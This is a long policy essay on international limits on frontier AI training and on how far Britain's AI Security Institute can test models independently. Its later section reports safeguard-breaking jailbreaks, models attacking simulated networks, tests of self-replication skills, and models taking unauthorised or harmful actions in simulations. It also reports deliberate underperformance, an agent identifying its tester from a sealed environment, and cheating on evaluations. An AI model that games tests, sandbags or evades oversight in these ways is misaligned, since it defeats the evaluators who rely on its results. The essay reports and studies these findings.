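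The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Existing models could stay in use. To make cheating difficult, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

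Scher and colleagues start with a low cap on training computation because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. A low cap is also politically easier to correct, because developers would welcome an increase but resist a cut, and they might already have trained a dangerous model by the time a cut was proposed.

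The parties could change the caps during negotiations or after the treaty came into force. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over amendments so that the rules can change quickly. That would help when the evidence changed, but it would leave most of the countries under the treaty without a vote on the caps.

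They acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, investors would lose money, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They accept all this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could accept the rest of their reasoning and still reject the treaty.

### Losing the ability to act

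Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* that a government that waits for clear danger before imposing such a cap may no longer be able to impose it. He lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain. He judges four to be reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to unmonitored places. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, entirely new approaches to AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive and spread without human help.

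A dangerous model would be a problem even if its developer kept it private. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful could run it. No one yet knows how a developer that promised to delete the model could prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. So inspectors would have to monitor what people ran on even small groups of chips, which is much harder than detecting large training runs.

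Barnett also thinks governments would get no clear warning before it was too late. Nobody can say, for instance, how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, but his recommendations are fairly modest, and none would stop a training run. He wants them to require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate, and pay for research on monitoring.

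Because the deadline isn't visible, the argument is also a weaker guide to when to act. It would have supported acting early five years ago and will still support it five years from now, whatever happens in between. It is most convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice, which are worth taking even if the deadline is far away. For a treaty as demanding as the one Scher and colleagues propose, a government would want some estimate of how long it could safely wait.

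### If the first limit is wrong

Critics reply that an early limit may restrict the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve models by letting them use more computation when they answer, which a cap on training does not affect. Better training methods would also let developers build more capable models without exceeding a fixed cap. Barnett responds that dangerous amounts of computation at the answering stage might still require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. To slow the improvement in methods, Barnett would restrict some AI research, as would Scher and colleagues. Governments would then have to question scientists about their work and decide which research to forbid, so a simple cap on computation could lead to a much more intrusive system.

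Winter and Bullock warn that a poor limit may also be hard to remove. Scher and colleagues rely on the power to amend the caps. A regulator can learn from using its powers, as some regulators did in other dangerous industries. Casper and colleagues limit the damage by starting with duties that would be only a small burden if they turned out to be unnecessary. They say, for example, that if a registration rule covers too many models, some companies will do extra paperwork.

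The same reply does not work for a cap on training, because people would notice the burden but could not see the benefit. If the cap prevented a disaster, the world would look much as if the danger had never existed. Voters might conclude that the experts had raised a false alarm, and might then reject a better limit later. The acid rain law avoided this, perhaps because it was cheap and scientists could measure the fall in pollution. But the problems it left out stayed unsolved for years.

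Scher and colleagues also leave open what evidence would end the halt. They cite a public statement that calls for "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence is safe, but they do not say who would decide when it had been reached. A treaty could instead expire after a few years unless its members renewed it, which would force them to review the evidence. But any member that wanted to resume training could refuse to renew.

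## The case that interests, not expertise, decide what states sign

States can refuse to join a treaty, just as they can refuse to renew one. Research on pollution and arms agreements has produced a third view, that a government's knowledge matters less than supporters of the other two views suppose. On this view, governments weigh what they would gain from a limit against what they would lose, and those that expect to lose overall stay out, however good their experts are.

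### Exposure and cost

The simplest version of this view needs only two facts about each state. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) restate their 1994 theory of pollution agreements, which classifies countries by how badly the pollution harms them and how much they would have to pay to reduce it. A "pusher" suffers a lot and can cut pollution cheaply, so it should push for strict rules. A "dragger" suffers little and would pay a lot. "Bystanders" have little at stake either way. "Intermediates" suffer badly but would also pay heavily, which limits their enthusiasm.

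Researchers can measure a country's exposure and costs before they look at how it negotiated, so the theory's predictions can turn out wrong. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested them on the talks about the ozone layer and about sulphur pollution in Europe. The predictions largely held for ozone. For sulphur, the theory explained the pushers, but most other countries were passive whichever group they belonged to. Rowlands later applied the theory to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted, while random guessing among the three kinds of response Rowlands allowed for would have got about eight right. Exposure and cost clearly matter, but they leave a lot unexplained.

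### Signing what they would have done anyway

Most states keep most of their treaties, and few treaties provide for punishing those that don't. Some scholars concluded that punishment is unnecessary, and that breaches usually come from vague wording or weak administration, which technical help can fix. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a less optimistic explanation. States choose which treaties to write, and they mostly write ones that ask for little, much as a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

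Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's "depth", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, many famous agreements are shallow. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and the second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in CFCs came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty.

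They use a simple model of trade to explain why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two states start with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut them by 5% will hold if a state that cheats would face two rounds of retaliation. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the penalties in world trade rules did become stronger as the rules became more demanding.

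Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements have survived without much enforcement. For example, a later US–Soviet treaty cut the warheads it covered by 40%. They reply that the Soviet political system was about to disappear, so nobody knows how many warheads the Soviet Union would have kept without the treaty. That is a fair point, but it also exposes a weakness in their measure of depth, which always depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty.

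For frontier AI, the guess would be about what developers plan to do. States could easily sign a cap on training computation that no company expected to reach, and they would probably comply with it. The very low cap that Scher and colleagues propose would be one of the deepest commitments any state has made.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world authority can force a state to keep a treaty. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying than by cheating or leaving. Penalties for cheating are useless if a state can avoid them by withdrawing.

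States often face a prisoners' dilemma. They all gain if every state holds back, but each gains more if it carries on while the others hold back. Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good, because only severe penalties would then deter free riders, and such penalties also hurt the states that impose them. In the models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), treaties improve little on having no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Two states that deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain full cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but three or more may not be able to.

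This is mildly encouraging for AI, since most frontier developers are in just two countries. But retaliation only works if the two sides will face each other again. If one side could gain a permanent advantage by cheating once, the other could not deter it by threatening to resume training afterwards.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives an example of enforcement that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state. These were due to start less than a year before the next presidential election, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before then. The EU had made keeping the steel tariffs a greater political risk for the president, without having to change anyone's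 mind about their economic effects.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable threat. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target. According to Barrett, a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, all at once. After the United States refused to join, Canada and Japan would ratify only with more generous accounting for their forests and other carbon sinks, so the treaty gained members by requiring less of them.

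### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose an AI disaster would do 2,000 units of harm to a state. Joining a limit would reduce the chance of that disaster by 2 percentage points, which is worth 2% of 2,000, or 40 units. The state would give up 100 units by complying. It refuses because joining would leave it 60 units worse off.

It then pays for expert studies, which find that the limit would reduce the risk by 2.5 points, worth 50, and would cost only 60. The state would still lose 10, so it refuses again. Another government offers it a side payment worth 15, in money or some other benefit, in return for joining, and the state signs. Later it comes to believe that its rivals will comply only half the time. If the whole reduction in risk depends on their restraint, its value falls to 25, and the state leaves.

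| Situation | Value of lower risk | Side payment | Cost of complying | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the studies | 40 | 0 | 100 | −60 |
| After the studies | 50 | 0 | 60 | −10 |
| With a side payment | 50 | 15 | 60 | +5 |
| Rivals comply half the time | 25 | 15 | 60 | −20 |

The studies reduced the side payment needed for the state to join from just over 60 to just over 10. If they had put the reduction in risk at more than 3 points, the state would have joined without any payment. They could also have found that the limit would do very little.

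Experts can change a government's beliefs about the size of the disaster, the effect of the limit and the cost of complying. They can also affect its trust in rivals, at least partly. With a payment of 15, the state stays in only if it expects rivals to comply more than 90% of the time, and good verification could justify that confidence. But somebody also has to act on a breach. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it knew about.

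Experts do not control the other terms in the calculation. They can estimate how a limit would affect a country's lead over a rival, but the government decides how much that lead is worth and how much weight to give to a disaster that may come after the next election. Other states decide how much to pay and whether to punish outsiders. If they imposed trade restrictions costing 30 on any state outside the agreement, this state would stay in even when it expected half-hearted compliance, because it would lose 20 by staying and 30 by leaving.

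The example also leaves out free riding. If rivals would keep the limit anyway, the state could enjoy much of the reduction in risk without accepting the limit itself, so the side payment would have to be larger. Barrett adds that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, because someone must also enforce them. The ozone fund, for example, depended on rich countries being willing to keep contributing.

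### Washington's reasons

On 19 November 2026 President Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. SI is short for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" where other reports have "robust". "Robust" would cover strict domestic rules as well as foreign ones, but either version rules out a binding international limit.

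In September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI business had just endorsed a coordinated slowdown, Trump objected that supporters of guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). A day later he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). At the end of the month, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves after a White House meeting (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

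"Things that won't happen" expresses a doubt about facts, and the government's own testers could in principle settle some of it, for instance by showing what a model can do in a cyberattack. "Whoever wins AI wins" is mainly a statement of interest, but it also rests on two factual beliefs, that the race has a lasting winner and that a limit would hold back the United States more than China. Better verification would weaken the second belief. But if the race does have a lasting winner, there is no next round, and self-enforcing agreements depend on one.

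By November the doubt had softened, and in Shenzhen Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports the same speech as a warning against putting American innovation under foreign control. He acknowledged some danger and still refused international rules, which suggests that interest was the stronger reason. However, a few public remarks are weak evidence, and "bad elements" could mean something much less serious than the dangers a treaty would address.

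The United States does sign international agreements about AI when they protect its position. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, agreeing to protect sensitive AI technology from "hostile actors". On the same day the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) describes both. The interest theory would predict this, since these controls mainly burden a rival.

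### Beijing's reasons

China's foreign ministry criticised the declaration the next day. Tseng reports that its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "forming exclusive groupings". A year earlier President Xi Jinping had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would set rules and treat AI as a public good for the international community. Chinese officials have said it could be based in Shanghai, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026).

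The complaint in these statements is about who writes the rules and who gets the technology, and no test result could settle it. The statements do not dispute that AI is dangerous. China would probably gain influence from a body on its own territory and lose it under rules written by an American-led group. As reported, Mao's remarks and Xi's proposal do not commit China to capping its own developers or accepting foreign inspections, so they do not show how it would respond to a binding limit it had helped write.

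American chip controls complicate any bargain. In Barrett's account, the Montreal Protocol deterred states from staying out partly by threatening to restrict trade with them. The United States already denies China its best chips, so a threat to withhold them would deter it less. Restoring access could be a valuable incentive to sign, but it would strengthen the competitor that Washington most wants to stay ahead of.

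### The Paris Call

Neither government signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise to work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and maintain ways to shut down their models. The declaration is non-binding, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* explains. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

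Early reports, including BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, named six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign. BetaKit notes the American and Chinese absences but gives no reason from either government. Their statements elsewhere that month suggest that signing conflicted with their interests, since the United States opposed outside control and China opposed groups led by others.

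The signatures fit the interest theory fairly well. The United States and China have the most frontier developers and so have the most to lose from strict rules, while most of the signatories have few or none. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, even though developers would bear the direct costs. Downs and colleagues' argument can account for this, because signing commits them to little that is new. For example, developers need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

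A state's absence from a declaration is also weak evidence of its attitude to limits. Seven weeks before hosting the Paris Call, France had not signed an appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In February 2025 China signed an earlier Paris summit's final statement, which called for international governance of AI, while the United States and Britain declined. Katz (2025), in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, quotes a British spokesman who said only that the two sides could not agree on every part. Britain had been running its own AI testing institute for more than a year by then, so in-house expertise was evidently not enough to make it sign even a non-binding text.

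### When states do not know their interests

Those who think expertise matters can reply, as Haas does, that governments often do not know their interests until experts estimate them. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta largely accept this. They write that a country acts on the damage it perceives, which can change even when the environment does not. West Germany changed its policy in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly acid rain had damaged their own forests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest that China would similarly favour cuts in greenhouse gases if it came to see its low-lying coast as more vulnerable to rising seas.

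Interests are much harder to measure for frontier AI than for acid rain. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether the United States is a dragger, which would lose a lot from a limit and gain little, or an intermediate, which would lose a lot but also avoid serious harm. The answer depends on how likely an AI disaster is and how much of the damage would fall on Americans. A president who believes that the dangers "won't happen" is in effect assuming that a limit has no benefit.

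Yet governments can cite uncertainty when cost is their real objection. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that the United States cited both scientific doubts and high costs in the climate talks. Trump has likewise given both kinds of reason on AI. An observer can tell which reason matters only by watching what a government does once the doubt is resolved. But Kawashima, whose interviews Sprinz and Vaahtoranta discuss, found that leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan pushed for emission cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost.

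### Three questions of fact

The case for building expertise first, the case for early limits and the case that interests decide what states sign lead to different expectations about three things. Evidence can help with each.

If a government's experts can learn only what developers choose to show them, it may spend years preparing and still depend on developers almost as much as before. Supporters of early limits would then have a stronger case for imposing legal duties at once.

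Some states matter to an agreement but decline to be bound by it. Has technical help ever led one of these reluctant states to accept a binding target? Those who stress expertise would expect better studies or training to change some states' positions, while those who stress interests would expect the change to come with money, cheaper technology or a threat.

A government has good reason to wait for experts if they can work out how much computation or what test result is dangerous. But if experts can only describe the risks on either side of a range, politicians will have to choose the number written into a limit themselves, however long they wait.

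## Can a government test frontier models for itself? The British institute

No British law requires developers to hand over models for testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, mainly with questions and simulated networks that its own staff designed. Its record is therefore good evidence of how much a government can learn beyond what developers choose to show it.

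### Staff and computing power

Normal civil service pay would attract few people who could work at a frontier developer. Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that AISI can offer technical experts about double the usual rate because the government counts their pay as research and development, a kind of capital spending. A faster approval process also shortens recruitment. Private companies still pay more, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

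Published figures for AISI's size measure different things. In May 2024 AISI reported a technical team of more than 30 researchers. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the whole institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, the US testing centre, which works out to somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. Higher salaries and grants may each explain part of the gap. The Alignment Project, which pays for outside research with money from AISI and its partners, had £27 million in total by February 2026. AISI's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it does.

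Running a test can be cheap. In December 2026 the median successful attack by the strongest model on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168 in computing. Building that network had taken five months, so skilled staff are probably scarcer than computing power, at least for this kind of work. But AISI found in mid-2026 that raising the limit on computing per attempt changed both the ability it measured and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

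### Getting the model

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI. A partnership with Google DeepMind also covers shared data and joint research.

These agreements can give AISI more access than a customer would get. Developers normally run filters that block requests for help with hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI can switch those filters off as a trusted partner, so its staff can measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. With the filters on, staff might conclude that a model is harmless when the filters had only blocked their requests.

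The arrangement had weaknesses well before 2026. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not test some models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers had promised pre-release access.

### Designing a test

The simplest tests are sets of questions. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI used more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience answered the same questions, which gave a human score for comparison. For hacking, AISI uses short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. In one comparison from mid-2026, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that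 a model reads and writes.

A short task tests one skill at a time, but a real attack may take dozens of steps. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of computers. The puzzles were too simple and poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders.

A model's score also depends on how much effort the testers put in. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave to a single model, and its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new set-up, the model could reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. A low score may therefore just mean that the testers stopped too soon, and AISI accepts that its results may generally understate what models can do.

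In biology, AISI asks models to write laboratory instructions and grades them out of ten. A score below five means that an essential part is missing. Staff then check some of the instructions in a real laboratory. AISI used the same kind of writing task when it found that AI gave non-experts an almost fivefold advantage in planning the recovery of a virus. That figure is a ratio of odds (4.7, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9), not of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would have been 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

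### Attacking the safeguards

AISI's staff also pose as attackers and try to make a model answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested.

Some systems were much harder to break than others. AISI tried to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort developers put into defence. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

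Developers get the details so they can fix the weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes joint attacks on its biological safeguards and "rapid feedback loops" for handling the testers' findings. Beaumont says such work with OpenAI and Anthropic has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with several discoveries. These acknowledgements are stronger evidence than AISI's own account, because developers have little reason to exaggerate the flaws an outsider found in their products.

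### Telling ministers and the public

AISI runs briefings and exercises for national security officials and other departments. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so technical findings can reach the prime minister through her.

In November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. It warned that AI which improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked AISI to publish it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will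 chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The public usually gets less detail than ministers and developers. The Trends Report leaves out the specifics of dangerous tasks to avoid helping attackers, and does not compare named developers. A reader can learn that one system took about 40 times as long to break as another, but not which companies made them. Withholding the names helps keep companies willing to cooperate, but customers cannot avoid the weaker system and outside researchers cannot check the comparison.

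### More than 30 models, one set of tests

The Trends Report brought together two years of results. AISI normally ran each task ten times on each model. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% to 50%. People with doctorates scored 38% on the biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%.

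AISI also tested skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as obtaining money and renting computers. On 11 simplified tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The models did worse at the later steps, such as keeping access to a computer, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Each developer can report on its own models, but it has no access to its rivals' unreleased ones and no reason to publicise that everyone's safeguards fail. AISI, by contrast, could tell ministers how fast the whole field was moving and that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested.

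In November 2025 AISI calculated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and later models exceeded that trend. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8 times to almost six times. A government that had commissioned a single study in 2025 would have been planning for less than half the growth implied by the later estimate.

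### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within six days, AISI had published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successes prove that the model could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

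The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It failed a second range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test did not measure its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

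Anthropic had already said that its model was dangerously good at finding software flaws. AISI tested the model on a network Anthropic had not designed, compared it with other models, and gave the government a clearer idea of which organisations were at risk. Two days after the results appeared, the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the threat. The Bank of England and the Treasury also arranged to discuss the danger to finance, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*.

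### Zero Energy

AISI then built a better-defended network, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for office work, management and research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no route deliberately built in for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

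The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. They had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research system's main administrator account, which would give them control of its Windows computers. They received no guidance beyond that objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

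The set-up helped the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team was watching it. One of Windows' defences against password theft was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Unlike most companies' networks, this one did not use the cloud.

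The set-up also contained a router error that let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore show what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that more computing or human guidance could improve their performance.

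The government learned from this test how the models performed against defences its own experts had helped review, and how little an attack would cost in computing. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably defeat any well-defended network or a capable security team.

AISI published these results on 1 December, more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's public release. It had also tested the model before release, but these findings came too late to affect the decision to release it. A law that made release depend on a test like Zero Energy would have to allow time for the test beforehand.

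### The access dispute

When the US government lifted its June 2026 order against foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. AISI could still test Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

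Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times they were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee responsible for business and technology, that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was in daily contact with developers and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his argument that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", which implies that AISI could miss one model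 and still follow the frontier.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* said that AISI would not get to test them.

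A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The policy could be consistent with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers went first. But if Britain tests second, it may not get to test a model before release, because the developer may launch it as soon as the American review ends.

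British ministers and officials lobbied the US government and the companies, including at the UN General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's story to news of the change on 11 October. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least 40 days.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* called the outcome a reversal of a White House ban, but ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident about the latest models but said a country that relies on someone else's technology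 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### How independent AISI is

AISI reaches the most independent of the three grades of knowledge in many hacking and biology tests, and in its attacks on safeguards, because it wrote the questions, built the networks and employed the testers. It has also published results that its partners would not have welcomed. On 28 September, during the access dispute, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

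When AISI measures models against companies' own risk thresholds, it is working at the middle grade, checking what a developer says. The developer has decided what counts as dangerous, and AISI tests whether the model has reached that point.

Without access to a model, the government may have only the developer's account of how it behaves. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI could not repeat the test at launch because it did not have the model. Britain also depends heavily on companies for information about training plans, internal use and incidents, which no law requires them to report. AISI's November letter to Burnham warned about work that happens mostly inside companies, so outsiders would find the warning harder to check than a result from a cyber range.

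A decision by a company or a foreign government can therefore lower AISI's grade from the strongest to the weakest between one model and the next.

### When a model recognises a test

Even full access may not be enough if a model behaves differently during testing. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. By December 2025 it had not detected a model doing this without being told to.

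In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could also work out that a dangerous-looking request comes from a government tester, and refuse it or answer badly.

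Cheating can have the opposite effect. If a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score may overstate the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Staff have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

AISI has tried to detect deliberate underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning and by training a classifier on its internal activity. The classifier worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models can refuse. AISI may depend more on developers as models get better at recognising tests.

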